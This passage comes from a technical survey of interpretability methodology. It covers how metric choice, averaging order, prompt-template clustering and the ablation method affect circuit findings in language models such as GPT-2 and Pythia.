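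Noise left the correct name with a probability of 0.13, so there was more to lose, and probability flagged both heads. But the metrics agreed less about the rest. The eight heads flagged by logit difference and the six flagged by KL divergence had five in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.56. (The third "harmful" head under noise is 0.10, the helpful head whose attention the noise disrupts.)

Zhang and Nanda then replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which cut the correct name's probability to 0.0005. They could no longer detect either harmful head using probability, but they still found both using logit difference. KL divergence isn't a safe substitute, since they missed both heads with it when they corrupted only the first "John" and "Mary". In either experiment, a researcher who used only the metric that failed would have concluded that no head works against the correct answer.

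The metric also affected the evidence that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact at the last token of the fact's subject. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP patches at that token and divided the sum by the total for the subject's middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token when measured by logit difference.

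Some results held across metrics. All three metrics flagged heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 on the Greater-Than task with token replacement. On the Python docstring task, they all flagged heads 3.0 and 3.6, which usually had the largest effects. Most disagreements involved heads closer to the threshold.

### KL divergence in circuit searches

KL divergence needs no chosen answer tokens, so researchers can use it for any next-token prediction. It also penalises a circuit for outperforming the full model. By contrast, an automated search that maximises the logit difference will drop components that lower it, even if they belong to the mechanism. When Conmy and colleagues ran an early version of ACDC that did this on IOI, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the published circuit. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they had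 tried, though it worked poorly on the docstring task.

A drawback of KL divergence is that it also counts changes unrelated to the task. If an ablation brings the probabilities of a name and "the" closer together, the KL divergence rises even when the probability of "Mary" relative to "John" stays the same.

Very small divergences can also be mostly rounding error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The functions add much larger terms that nearly cancel, so the tiny total contains the rounding errors of those terms. If an edge shifts the logit difference by 0.001 on a prompt where the two names are equally likely, the true KL divergence is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, only twice the rounding unit of the usual 32-bit numbers. Yang and colleagues found errors in 19% to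 59% of edge scores in GPT-2 models. Their repaired code, which computes the divergence directly from the logits, removed nearly all of these errors. The usual fix, setting negative values to zero, leaves incorrect positive values unchanged. Scores for edges with large effects should be fairly reliable, but a ranking of the weakest edges may be little more than noise.

### Accuracy at the floor and the ceiling

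Accuracy is easy to interpret because it counts how often the model is right, but it doesn't detect changes that leave the top-ranked token the same. In a 2026 study of head ablation, Huang measured accuracy and log-probability on two tasks in GPT-2 small, using 200 prompts per task.

| Task | Accuracy | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.0% | −7.44 |
| Copying a repeated word | 99.5% | −0.83 |

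On addition, no ablation could lower the accuracy, so a researcher using that metric would find that ablating any head does no harm, even though the log-probability could still fall. On copying, accuracy could drop a lot, but a helpful ablation could correct only one more prompt.

A mean log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of about 44% for the correct word, so it had plenty of room to rise or fall. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, on prompts Huang hadn't used to choose the heads. That cuts the correct word's probability by about a third, which doesn't necessarily change the top-ranked word. The addition floor recurred in DistilGPT2, but the ceiling did not, because that model copied correctly on only 90.0% of prompts.

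A threshold can also distort the comparison between components. Suppose three heads each add 1.2 to the logit difference. If the difference is 3.5 before ablation, ablating any one head leaves "Mary" ahead and accuracy doesn't change. If it is 1.0, ablating any one flips the answer. Accuracy therefore makes the heads look irrelevant in the first case and decisive in the second, even though each adds 1.2 in both.

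The lowest accuracy a model reaches under ablation also depends on the baseline. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy near 33%, the level of random guessing. Counterfactual ablation lowered it to 0%, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. An accuracy of 30% would therefore be a total failure under mean ablation but a partial success under counterfactual ablation.

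### What the logit difference leaves out

The logit difference depends on only two of the 50,000 tokens. If an ablation makes "the" the most likely next word but leaves the gap between the names unchanged, the score stays the same, although the model no longer produces a name. For multiple-choice questions, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a broader comparison, scoring the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options.

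The score can also change a lot while the answer stays the same, as in the fall from 6 to 4. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) therefore report two kinds of faithfulness in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the task metric divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is how often the circuit and the full model have the same top-ranked token. They consider hard faithfulness closer to the model's behaviour, but it has the same threshold problem as accuracy.

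Heimersheim and Nanda point out a further risk in denoising, where a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial recovery. The corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong name, for example with a logit difference of −3.5. Damage makes the output more uniform, which moves the score towards zero. Checking the two log-probabilities separately exposes this, because restored information should make "Mary" more likely, whereas general damage might only make "John" less likely.

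### The order of averaging

To compute the percentage of logit difference recovered over many prompts, researchers can average before or after dividing. Take two prompts:

| | Full model | Ablated model | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

Averaging first gives the ratio of means, (3.0 + 0.5)/(4.0 + 0.1), or 85%. Dividing first gives the mean of ratios, (75% + 500%)/2, or 288%. The first method weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 has 98% of the weight. The second method weights the prompts equally, and prompt 2 dominates the result because its denominator is close to zero.

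The original test of the IOI circuit used the ratio of means. In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The scores for the middle half of the prompts still spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Recent papers still use the mean of ratios. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which studies arithmetic, starts its search with 100 edges and adds 20 at a time until the mean is between 99% and 101%. A single prompt with a tiny denominator could decide where such a search stops. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also averages ratios, but first subtracts the fully ablated model's logit difference from both the numerator and the denominator. If counterfactual ablation makes the model prefer the other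 answer, that subtraction makes the denominator larger, so extreme ratios should be rarer.

Dividing by a small probability magnifies the differences between layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced an extremely sharp peak that an earlier study had reported for arithmetic in GPT-J. The metric divided the change in the correct answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run, which was usually tiny.

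Reporting the ratio of means with the median and spread of the per-prompt ratios avoids most of these problems. The spread is needed because ratios of 40% on one prompt and 160% on another average to 100%, even though the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on either prompt.

Whether scores above 100% are good is a separate question. A circuit can exceed 100% by leaving out the components that hurt performance, and it can reach exactly 100% by leaving out those and half of the helpful ones. Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics in the MIB benchmark because researchers want different things from it. Both use the curve of the fraction recovered against circuit size, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so lower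 is better. If one method's circuits recovered 120% at every size and another's recovered 80%, the first would have the higher performance ratio (1.2 to 0.8), but both would have a distance of 0.2.

### Putting metrics on a common scale

A researcher can compute all five metrics from the same run of the model, so using several takes little extra compute, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it. But the metrics have different units, so a fall of 0.5 in the logit difference can't be compared directly with a KL divergence of 0.1. To check whether two metrics agree, a researcher has to convert both to a common scale, and each of the usual scales discards some information.

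**Sign** shows only whether a component helps or hurts, so a trivial effect counts as much as a large one. KL divergence from the full model has no sign to compare. The other metrics can disagree on sign without either being wrong. For example, an ablation that lowers both names' logits, but "John" more than "Mary", raises the logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") and can lower the probability of "Mary".

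**Rank** keeps the order of the components but discards the gaps between their scores. Two lists of the top 20 heads can therefore differ because of tiny score differences around twentieth place. In *Weight Patching* (2026), though, KL divergence and a measure of similarity between internal activations picked out nearly the same 20 heads and 200 neurons.

Metrics can rank components differently even when they agree on every prompt. Suppose head A lowers the logit difference from 6 to 3 on confident prompts, head B lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5 on an equal number of uncertain prompts, and neither head affects the other's prompts. A's average effect on the logit difference is three times B's. But if there are only two possible tokens, A lowers the probability by 0.04 on its prompts and B lowers it by 0.24 on its own, so probability ranks B first.

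**Fraction recovered** rescales a metric so that a reference run scores 0 and the full model scores 1. This discards the absolute size of the effect, so recovering half of a logit difference of 0.2 scores the same as recovering half of 4.0. The fraction also still depends on the metric. In the two-token case, suppose the logit difference is 6 for the full model, 4 for the ablated model and 0 for the reference run. The ablated model retains 67% of the logit difference, 97% of the probability gain and 98% of the log-probability gain. With a 90% threshold, the circuit would fail on the first metric and pass on the other two.

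## Prompts and templates

Most experiments score hundreds or thousands of prompts, which a program usually generates from a few sentence templates. The IOI dataset, as Miller and colleagues describe it, has 15 templates, each of which can present the two names in either order. The program fills in the names and often a place and an object. A set of 10,000 prompts therefore contains the same 15 sentences as a set of 100, with different words in the gaps.

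Prompts from one template share grammar, length and most of their words, so an ablation tends to affect them similarly. If a head is unusually important in one template, all of that template's prompts raise the average effect together. The formula σ/√*n* assumes independent prompts, so it gives too small a standard error.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists had the same problem, which Herbert Clark named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A common analysis treated the people as a random sample from a population but treated the words as fixed, as if no other words existed. A significant result then meant that new people would probably also read those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs. It didn't support a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because those 20 nouns might happen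 to be easy to read.

Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, produced at least ten times as many false positives as they should have.

Lecture slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise a reply to Clark, which argues that the bias is much smaller if experimenters match the words across conditions. Most ablation experiments do this by comparing the full and the ablated model on the same prompt, so a template that is easy for the model is easy in both runs. But matching doesn't help if the ablation does more damage in some templates than in others.

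A result on IOI can support the claim that it would hold for new names in the same 15 templates, or the stronger claim that it would hold for new templates, such as "At the store Mary met John, and John handed a drink to". How the data is split determines which claim an experiment tests. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) divides 60,000 IOI prompts by pair of names, so that no pair appears in both the training and the validation set. This split tests whether a circuit works for new pairs of names. Testing whether it works for new wording would require holding out whole templates.

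### The design effect

Let the measured effect on prompt *j* of template *t* be

$$y_{t,j} = \mu + u_t + e_{t,j}$$

where μ is the average over all templates, $u_t$ is the amount by which template *t* differs from it, and $e_{t,j}$ is the remaining variation between prompts. If these two terms have variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$, the total variance is $\sigma^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_P^2$. The within-template correlation, ρ, is the share of that variance that comes from templates, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma^2$.

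With *k* templates and *m* prompts from each, the average effect has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{km} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance with clustering to the variance that *km* independent prompts would give. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

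If 600 prompts come from 15 templates, with 40 per template, and prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8 and the effective sample size is about 68 prompts. With a per-prompt standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 0.121, but the usual formula, which treats prompts as independent, gives 0.041. A test using 0.041 would give a significant result about 51% of the time when the true average was zero, instead of 5%. This is about the tenfold inflation that Forster and Dickinson found in their extreme cases.

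| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 2.8 | 54 |
| 15 | 40 | 600 | 8.8 | 68 |
| 15 | 400 | 6,000 | 80.8 | 74 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.8 | 214 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.0 | 600 |

With 15 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 15/0.2, or 75, however many names the program inserts. Spreading the same 600 prompts over 60 templates roughly triples the effective sample size. The correlation of 0.2 is only an example, and the real value depends on the model, the task and the metric.

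### Resampling templates and fitting a mixed model

The ordinary bootstrap draws individual prompts, so nearly every resample of 600 prompts contains all 15 templates, and the interval leaves out the variation between them. To include it, the researcher draws 15 templates with replacement and keeps every prompt from each. A typical resample then lacks about five of the templates and contains some others two or three times. With only 15 templates, the intervals are still slightly too narrow.

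A simpler way to estimate an average effect is to average over the prompts within each template and treat the 15 averages as the data. In the example, the template variance is 0.2 and the prompt variance is 0.8, so the averages have a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/40, or 0.22. Dividing by 15 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.121 again.

A mixed model estimates the two variances separately. In the simplest case, it subtracts the 0.02 due to prompts from 0.22, which leaves 0.20 for templates. Unlike the design effect formula, it can also handle several groupings at once, such as templates, names and objects. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends such models over the older practice of running one test across people and another across words. But mixed models account only for the groupings that the researcher specifies.

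The template variance also shows how much an effect can differ from one template to another. Suppose ablating a head has an average effect of 0.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 1.15. The average is clearly positive, but if the templates have a standard deviation of 0.45, the effect in a single new template could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 1.8. The head may therefore hardly matter in some ordinary sentences, even though it matters on average.

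Name order needs different treatment because IOI prompts have only two orders, and there is no need to generalise beyond them. Reporting a result for each order makes more sense than estimating a variance from two values.

### Name order in IOI

Researchers label the two name orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the correct answer and B is the other name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is ABBA. Changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" makes it BABA. In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit recovered consistently more of the logit difference on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. The mix of orders in a dataset therefore affects the circuit's score, even if every other setting stays the same.

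Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average, because otherwise the average may partly result from very high scores offsetting very low ones.

The model may solve the two orders differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head that attends to a token, the method splits the head's input into signals, each one earlier component's output along one direction. It removes the most important signals until the head no longer attends to that token, then repeats the process for the components that produced them. This takes a single run of the model and needs no corrupted prompt.

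They applied the method to prompts balanced across both name orders and 15 wordings, using only prompts the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap, counting two edges as the same only if they carried the same signal. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference within them. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller clusters that corresponded to wording. The grouping that matters for a design effect can therefore differ between models, even on the same prompts.

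Much of the difference in GPT-2 small comes from head 9.9, one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. It belongs to the circuit under both orders but receives very different signals. In BABA prompts the correct name comes second, and four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". In ABBA prompts the correct name comes first, so that cue can't work, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals sampled in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of interpretability, so the exact wording is tentative, though the clustering doesn't depend on it.

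### Prompts on which the circuit fails

A circuit can have high average faithfulness and still fail badly on some kinds of prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts in three published circuits. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit for all million pairs. Because they paired the prompts freely, this was resample ablation. They also ran a gentler test that kept the original datasets' pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

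| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | 99th percentile, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, matched pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The IOI circuit did much better on average with matched prompts, but its worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The failures occurred on ordinary sentences. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model strongly favours "Tiffany", but with one corrupted prompt the circuit's top prediction is "them". The Greater-Than circuit was more robust, and its top prediction was the same as the model's even in the ten worst cases.

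Many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. They may be right, but the ten worst pairs are limited evidence for this because they contain only six different clean prompts. One prompt, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, appears in four of the pairs, and another four pairs involve a basketball. In all ten, the correct answer is a typically female name and the names in the corrupted prompt are typically male, so gender might explain the pattern just as well as romance. The dataset has only eight objects, which is too few to separate these explanations or to predict what would happen with a new object.

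Each clean prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso counted them as 1,000 samples when they calculated how reliably the sample bounds the worst cases.

Changing the template can also make the model itself fail. In the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the standard prompts. When the added sentence instead repeated the wrong name a third time, the error rate was only 0.4%. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses similar prompts to test the circuit. If the circuit works by suppressing whichever name is repeated, it should do badly when the correct name appears three times. A few templates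 chosen to break a proposed mechanism can test it better than thousands of prompts that satisfy its assumptions.

### Steering vectors from differently worded prompts

Prompt wording also affects steering. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, trained steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets, each about one behaviour or personality trait. Each vector was the average difference between activations on prompts that showed the behaviour and on prompts that showed its opposite. Braun prepared the training prompts in seven ways, varying whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the final answer.

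Sampling error was small. With the standard prompt type, a vector from 100 randomly chosen pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500 pairs on most datasets (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular). The prompt type mattered far more, with similarities between vectors from different prompt types ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Part of this gap arises because, when the prompt already includes the answer, the activations come from a model about to produce the token after the answer rather than the answer itself.

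Yet all seven types of vector worked about equally well on average when Braun tested them on the same standard prompts. For many pairs of types, the effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with another. Agreement on individual prompts was much weaker and sometimes negative. Depending on the type, the vector pushed 29% to 43% of test prompts in the wrong direction. The training prompt thus had little effect on the average result but a considerable effect on which prompts the vector helped. Because the test format stayed fixed, these results don't show how well a vector works when the user's wording changes.

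### Different edges, same computation

If two vectors can point in different directions and have similar effects, two circuits might also share few edges and still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with the 75 circuits from their copying experiment, three draws for each combination of five Pythia models and five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a control).

Makou and colleagues drew all the words in each prompt from one band and matched the bands for word length, so the task stayed the same while the vocabulary changed.

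The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the share of edges common to all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest. Circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger in the four larger models. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands reached 71.7% on the rarer words.

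**Transfer.** Makou and colleagues tested whether the band-specific edges were specialised for their band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. Specialised edges should help mainly on their own band. Makou and colleagues used counterfactual ablation for the main test and repeated it with mean and zero ablation. The last three columns give the gain on the edges' own band minus the average gain on the other bands.

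| Model | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands | Difference, counterfactual | Difference, mean | Difference, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.016 | 0.068 | −0.001 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.001 |

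The selected edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, so they were not highly specialised. They were still useful, since random sets of the same number of edges added at most 0.028.

The small advantage that remains under counterfactual ablation is statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method because it vanishes under zero ablation. That argument is weak for the three largest models, because the added edges gained at most 0.004 on any band under zero ablation, leaving almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the differences in those models are larger than before, though not significant. The results rule out strong specialisation but are compatible with a small amount.

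Edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest recovery in the largest model. Adding the edges found in only three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models.

**Swapping activations.** Makou and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on the circuits. They took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's correct answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same when both prompts came from the same band.

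**Power.** A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference. Makou and colleagues estimate that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They treat the 15 comparisons per model (five conditions in three draws) as independent, but acknowledge that the comparisons are clustered within draws and share circuits. If comparisons in the same draw had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8, and the smallest detectable advantage would rise by about a third, to between 0.017 and 0.035.

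In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, Makou and colleagues accounted for the clustering directly by shuffling the labels of three frequency bands within each draw, which gives 216 possible arrangements. They then checked how often a shuffled advantage was as large as the real one. Only Pythia-410M's advantage remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was only 0.019.

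As a positive control, Makou and colleagues checked that their methods could detect real specialisation. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, in which the first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

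| | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 | −0.056 |

Transfer here is a ratio of accuracies in the first column and a ratio of gains in the second. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests do detect two separate mechanisms. But this control was an extreme case, and it doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that overlap heavily in a pretrained model. The circuits also include or exclude an edge at all token positions at once, so the tests could miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

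### Reading a low overlap

In the copying experiment, even circuits from the same band had an average overlap below the 0.8 threshold that Méloux and colleagues propose, so they would count as unstable in every model. Although the list of edges varied between draws, the behaviour that the circuits reproduced was stable. A circuit from one draw was 99% to 102% as accurate on another draw's test prompts as on its own.

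What a low overlap between circuits shows depends on the claim. If a paper states that a particular edge is part of the mechanism, that edge should reappear when the search runs on new prompts, and a low overlap counts against the claim. If a paper states that the model handles two kinds of prompt by different mechanisms, a low overlap is weak evidence for the claim. Each circuit should also fail, or at least do worse, on the other kind of prompt.

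High overlap between circuits can also hide differences. Head 9.9 belongs to the circuits for both name orders but responds to different signals in each. Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one order works on the other. Without that test, the two clusters in GPT-2 small are good evidence that different information reaches the same head, but weaker evidence that the model needs two separate circuits.

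## Whether disagreement between procedures is an error or a different question

If two procedures measure the same quantity and disagree, at least one is wrong. But two ablation procedures may measure different quantities, in which case a gap between their results isn't necessarily an error in either, and the average may not measure anything useful.

### Three sources of disagreement

Two procedures can disagree because one of them is mistaken. Zeroing 64 channels after the output projection, for example, is a mistake if the aim is to ablate one head. A subtler mistake comes from the first tests of ACDC. Two of the rival methods scored components, not edges, so Conmy and colleagues turned the scores into a circuit by including every edge between two high-scoring components. As Miller and colleagues point out, two components can both matter while the edge between them doesn't, so this conversion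 may make it impossible to rank the edges correctly.

Two procedures can disagree because they are imperfect measures of the same quantity. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) removed selected directions from one component of a small transformer in two ways, by editing its weights and by changing its activation during the run. The methods are mathematically equivalent if they remove the same directions, and in practice the model's scores then differed by less than 0.00001 logits. When Khemais estimated the directions from different data for the activation method only, the gap rose to as much as 6.6 logits, in networks whose typical scores were 4 to 8.5. The two methods still had the same target, so the whole gap came from errors in estimating the directions.

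**Two sound measures of different quantities.** Breaking a behaviour and restoring it can find different components, as the invented circuit with components A, B and C showed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two methods estimate different causal quantities. Let $Y(m, r)$ be the score when the component's activation comes from prompt $m$ and the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$. Then

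$$\text{restoring} = Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{breaking} = Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean})$$

Both equations measure the effect of switching one component between its corrupted and clean activations, but each does so with the rest of the model in a different state. The difference between the two results is an interaction, meaning how much the component's effect depends on that state.

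Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the correct name to the output. Restoring it raises the logit difference by 2.575, while breaking it lowers the difference by only 0.294. The head can contribute a lot when the rest of the model has no clean information, but breaking it has little effect when everything else is intact. The two numbers measure different effects, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong.

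This difference changes how heads are ranked. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring ranks four of the backup heads between 4th and 12th of 144, while breaking ranks them between 15th and 128th. Breaking ranks all nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it in the top 26, but restoring ranks them between 19th and 139th, because their signals are useful only if later heads also have clean information.

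The size of the disagreement depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted IOI prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

### An edge that carries only position

Miller and colleagues' clearest example of two different questions uses a model built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Since nobody trained the model, researchers can read the correct algorithm from the program. The model outputs, at each position, the proportion of the preceding characters that are "x". The example works as follows:

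1. The model has two layers with one head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP block and the second layer's head.
2. The head reads the MLP block's output and also has an edge directly from the input. The only information it uses from that edge is the position of each token.
3. Positions don't vary between prompts. The third token is in third place whatever character it is.
4. Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with one from another prompt, which contains the same positions. The output doesn't change, so the edge is not part of the circuit.
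5. Zero ablation deletes the positions, which the head needs. The edge is therefore part of the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct when they tested ACDC and two other discovery methods, and none of the three fully recovered it. The methods appeared to fail because they used resample ablation or an approximation of it, which requires a different circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the two component-based methods to score edges, then compared all three with the circuit that resample ablation requires. Every method recovered it perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model that reverses a sequence.

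Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues see the same choice in IOI. They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between names.

A similar case occurs in a trained language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B two-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 MLP neurons by their effect under zero ablation. Zeroing all 12 cut the logit gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed the gap by about 1% or less. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, with a typical deviation of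 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53.

A researcher who ran only zero ablation and the random control might have concluded that these neurons store facts about capitals. The model does depend on them, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular question. That result also depends on where the replacements came from. All the questions had the same format, so the neurons could still carry information that distinguishes this format from ordinary prose.

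Compiled models are useful for studying baselines but poorly suited to studying interactions. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no difference between the effects of breaking and restoring any component, because the compiler keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained ones.

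### Patching measures contrast, ablation measures level

Khemais proves a more general result about patching and ablation. Suppose a model chooses between two answers according to the sign of a score, and the score is a sum of contributions:

$$s(x) = c_0(x) + c_1(x) + \dots + c_k(x)$$

Here $c_i(x)$ is component *i*'s contribution on input $x$, and $c_0(x)$ comes from the rest of the model. Take two inputs, A with a positive score and B with a negative one. Replacing component *i*'s contribution on B with a value $a$ changes the score by $a - c_i(B)$. Patching from A uses $a = c_i(A)$, and ablation in Khemais's sense deletes the contribution, so $a = 0$. The two changes are

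$$\text{patching: } c_i(A) - c_i(B) \qquad \text{ablation: } -c_i(B)$$

Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions to two inputs, while ablation measures its contribution to one of them. The size of either quantity does not limit the size of the other.

For example, suppose three components each contribute 1 on A and −0.5 on B, and the rest of the model contributes 0.5 on both. The score is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 on A and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on B.

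| Intervention on B | Score | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | – |
| Patch any one component from A | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate any one component | −0.5 | No |
| Ablate all three components | 0.5 | Yes |

Every component is decisive when judged by patching but dispensable when judged by single ablations. Both results are correct, because one component's signal from A is enough to reverse the decision, and any two components are enough to maintain it. The opposite happens when a component contributes 2 on both inputs. Patching it does nothing, while ablating it lowers the score by 2. The positional edge and Yavuz's 12 neurons behave like this.

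The example produces a strong patching effect and a weak ablation effect even though nothing in it compensates for a missing component, so this pattern is not enough to demonstrate self-repair. McGrath and colleagues had better evidence for self-repair because they measured how later layers changed after an ablation. The example also doesn't involve an interaction of the kind found in head 9.9, since breaking A with a component from B and restoring B with a component from A both move the score by exactly 1.5.

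Khemais also trained small transformers on a lookup task in which a marker indicates whether the displayed key is literal or encoded. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block switched the answer in 85% of a small set of test pairs. Ablating the weights that feed the same output left 57% of the answers correct. The two procedures disagree less here than in the constructed case, since the ablation caused many errors.

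The additive model is only an approximation for real transformers, where ablating one component changes what later ones compute. Across 39 ablations, the additive model predicted the network's answers less well when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). Khemais initially saw a clean threshold between good and bad predictions in 14 of these ablations, but it disappeared when the other 25 were included.

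The choice of method can also affect where a function seems to be located. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares heads with the same number across the layers of a transformer for tabular data. For head 2, ablation has its largest effect at layer 0, while patching has its largest effect at layer 6. For heads 0 and 1, the effects of both methods peak at layers 12 to 13.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

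Even one procedure may not have a unique right answer. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) extends the term to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria.

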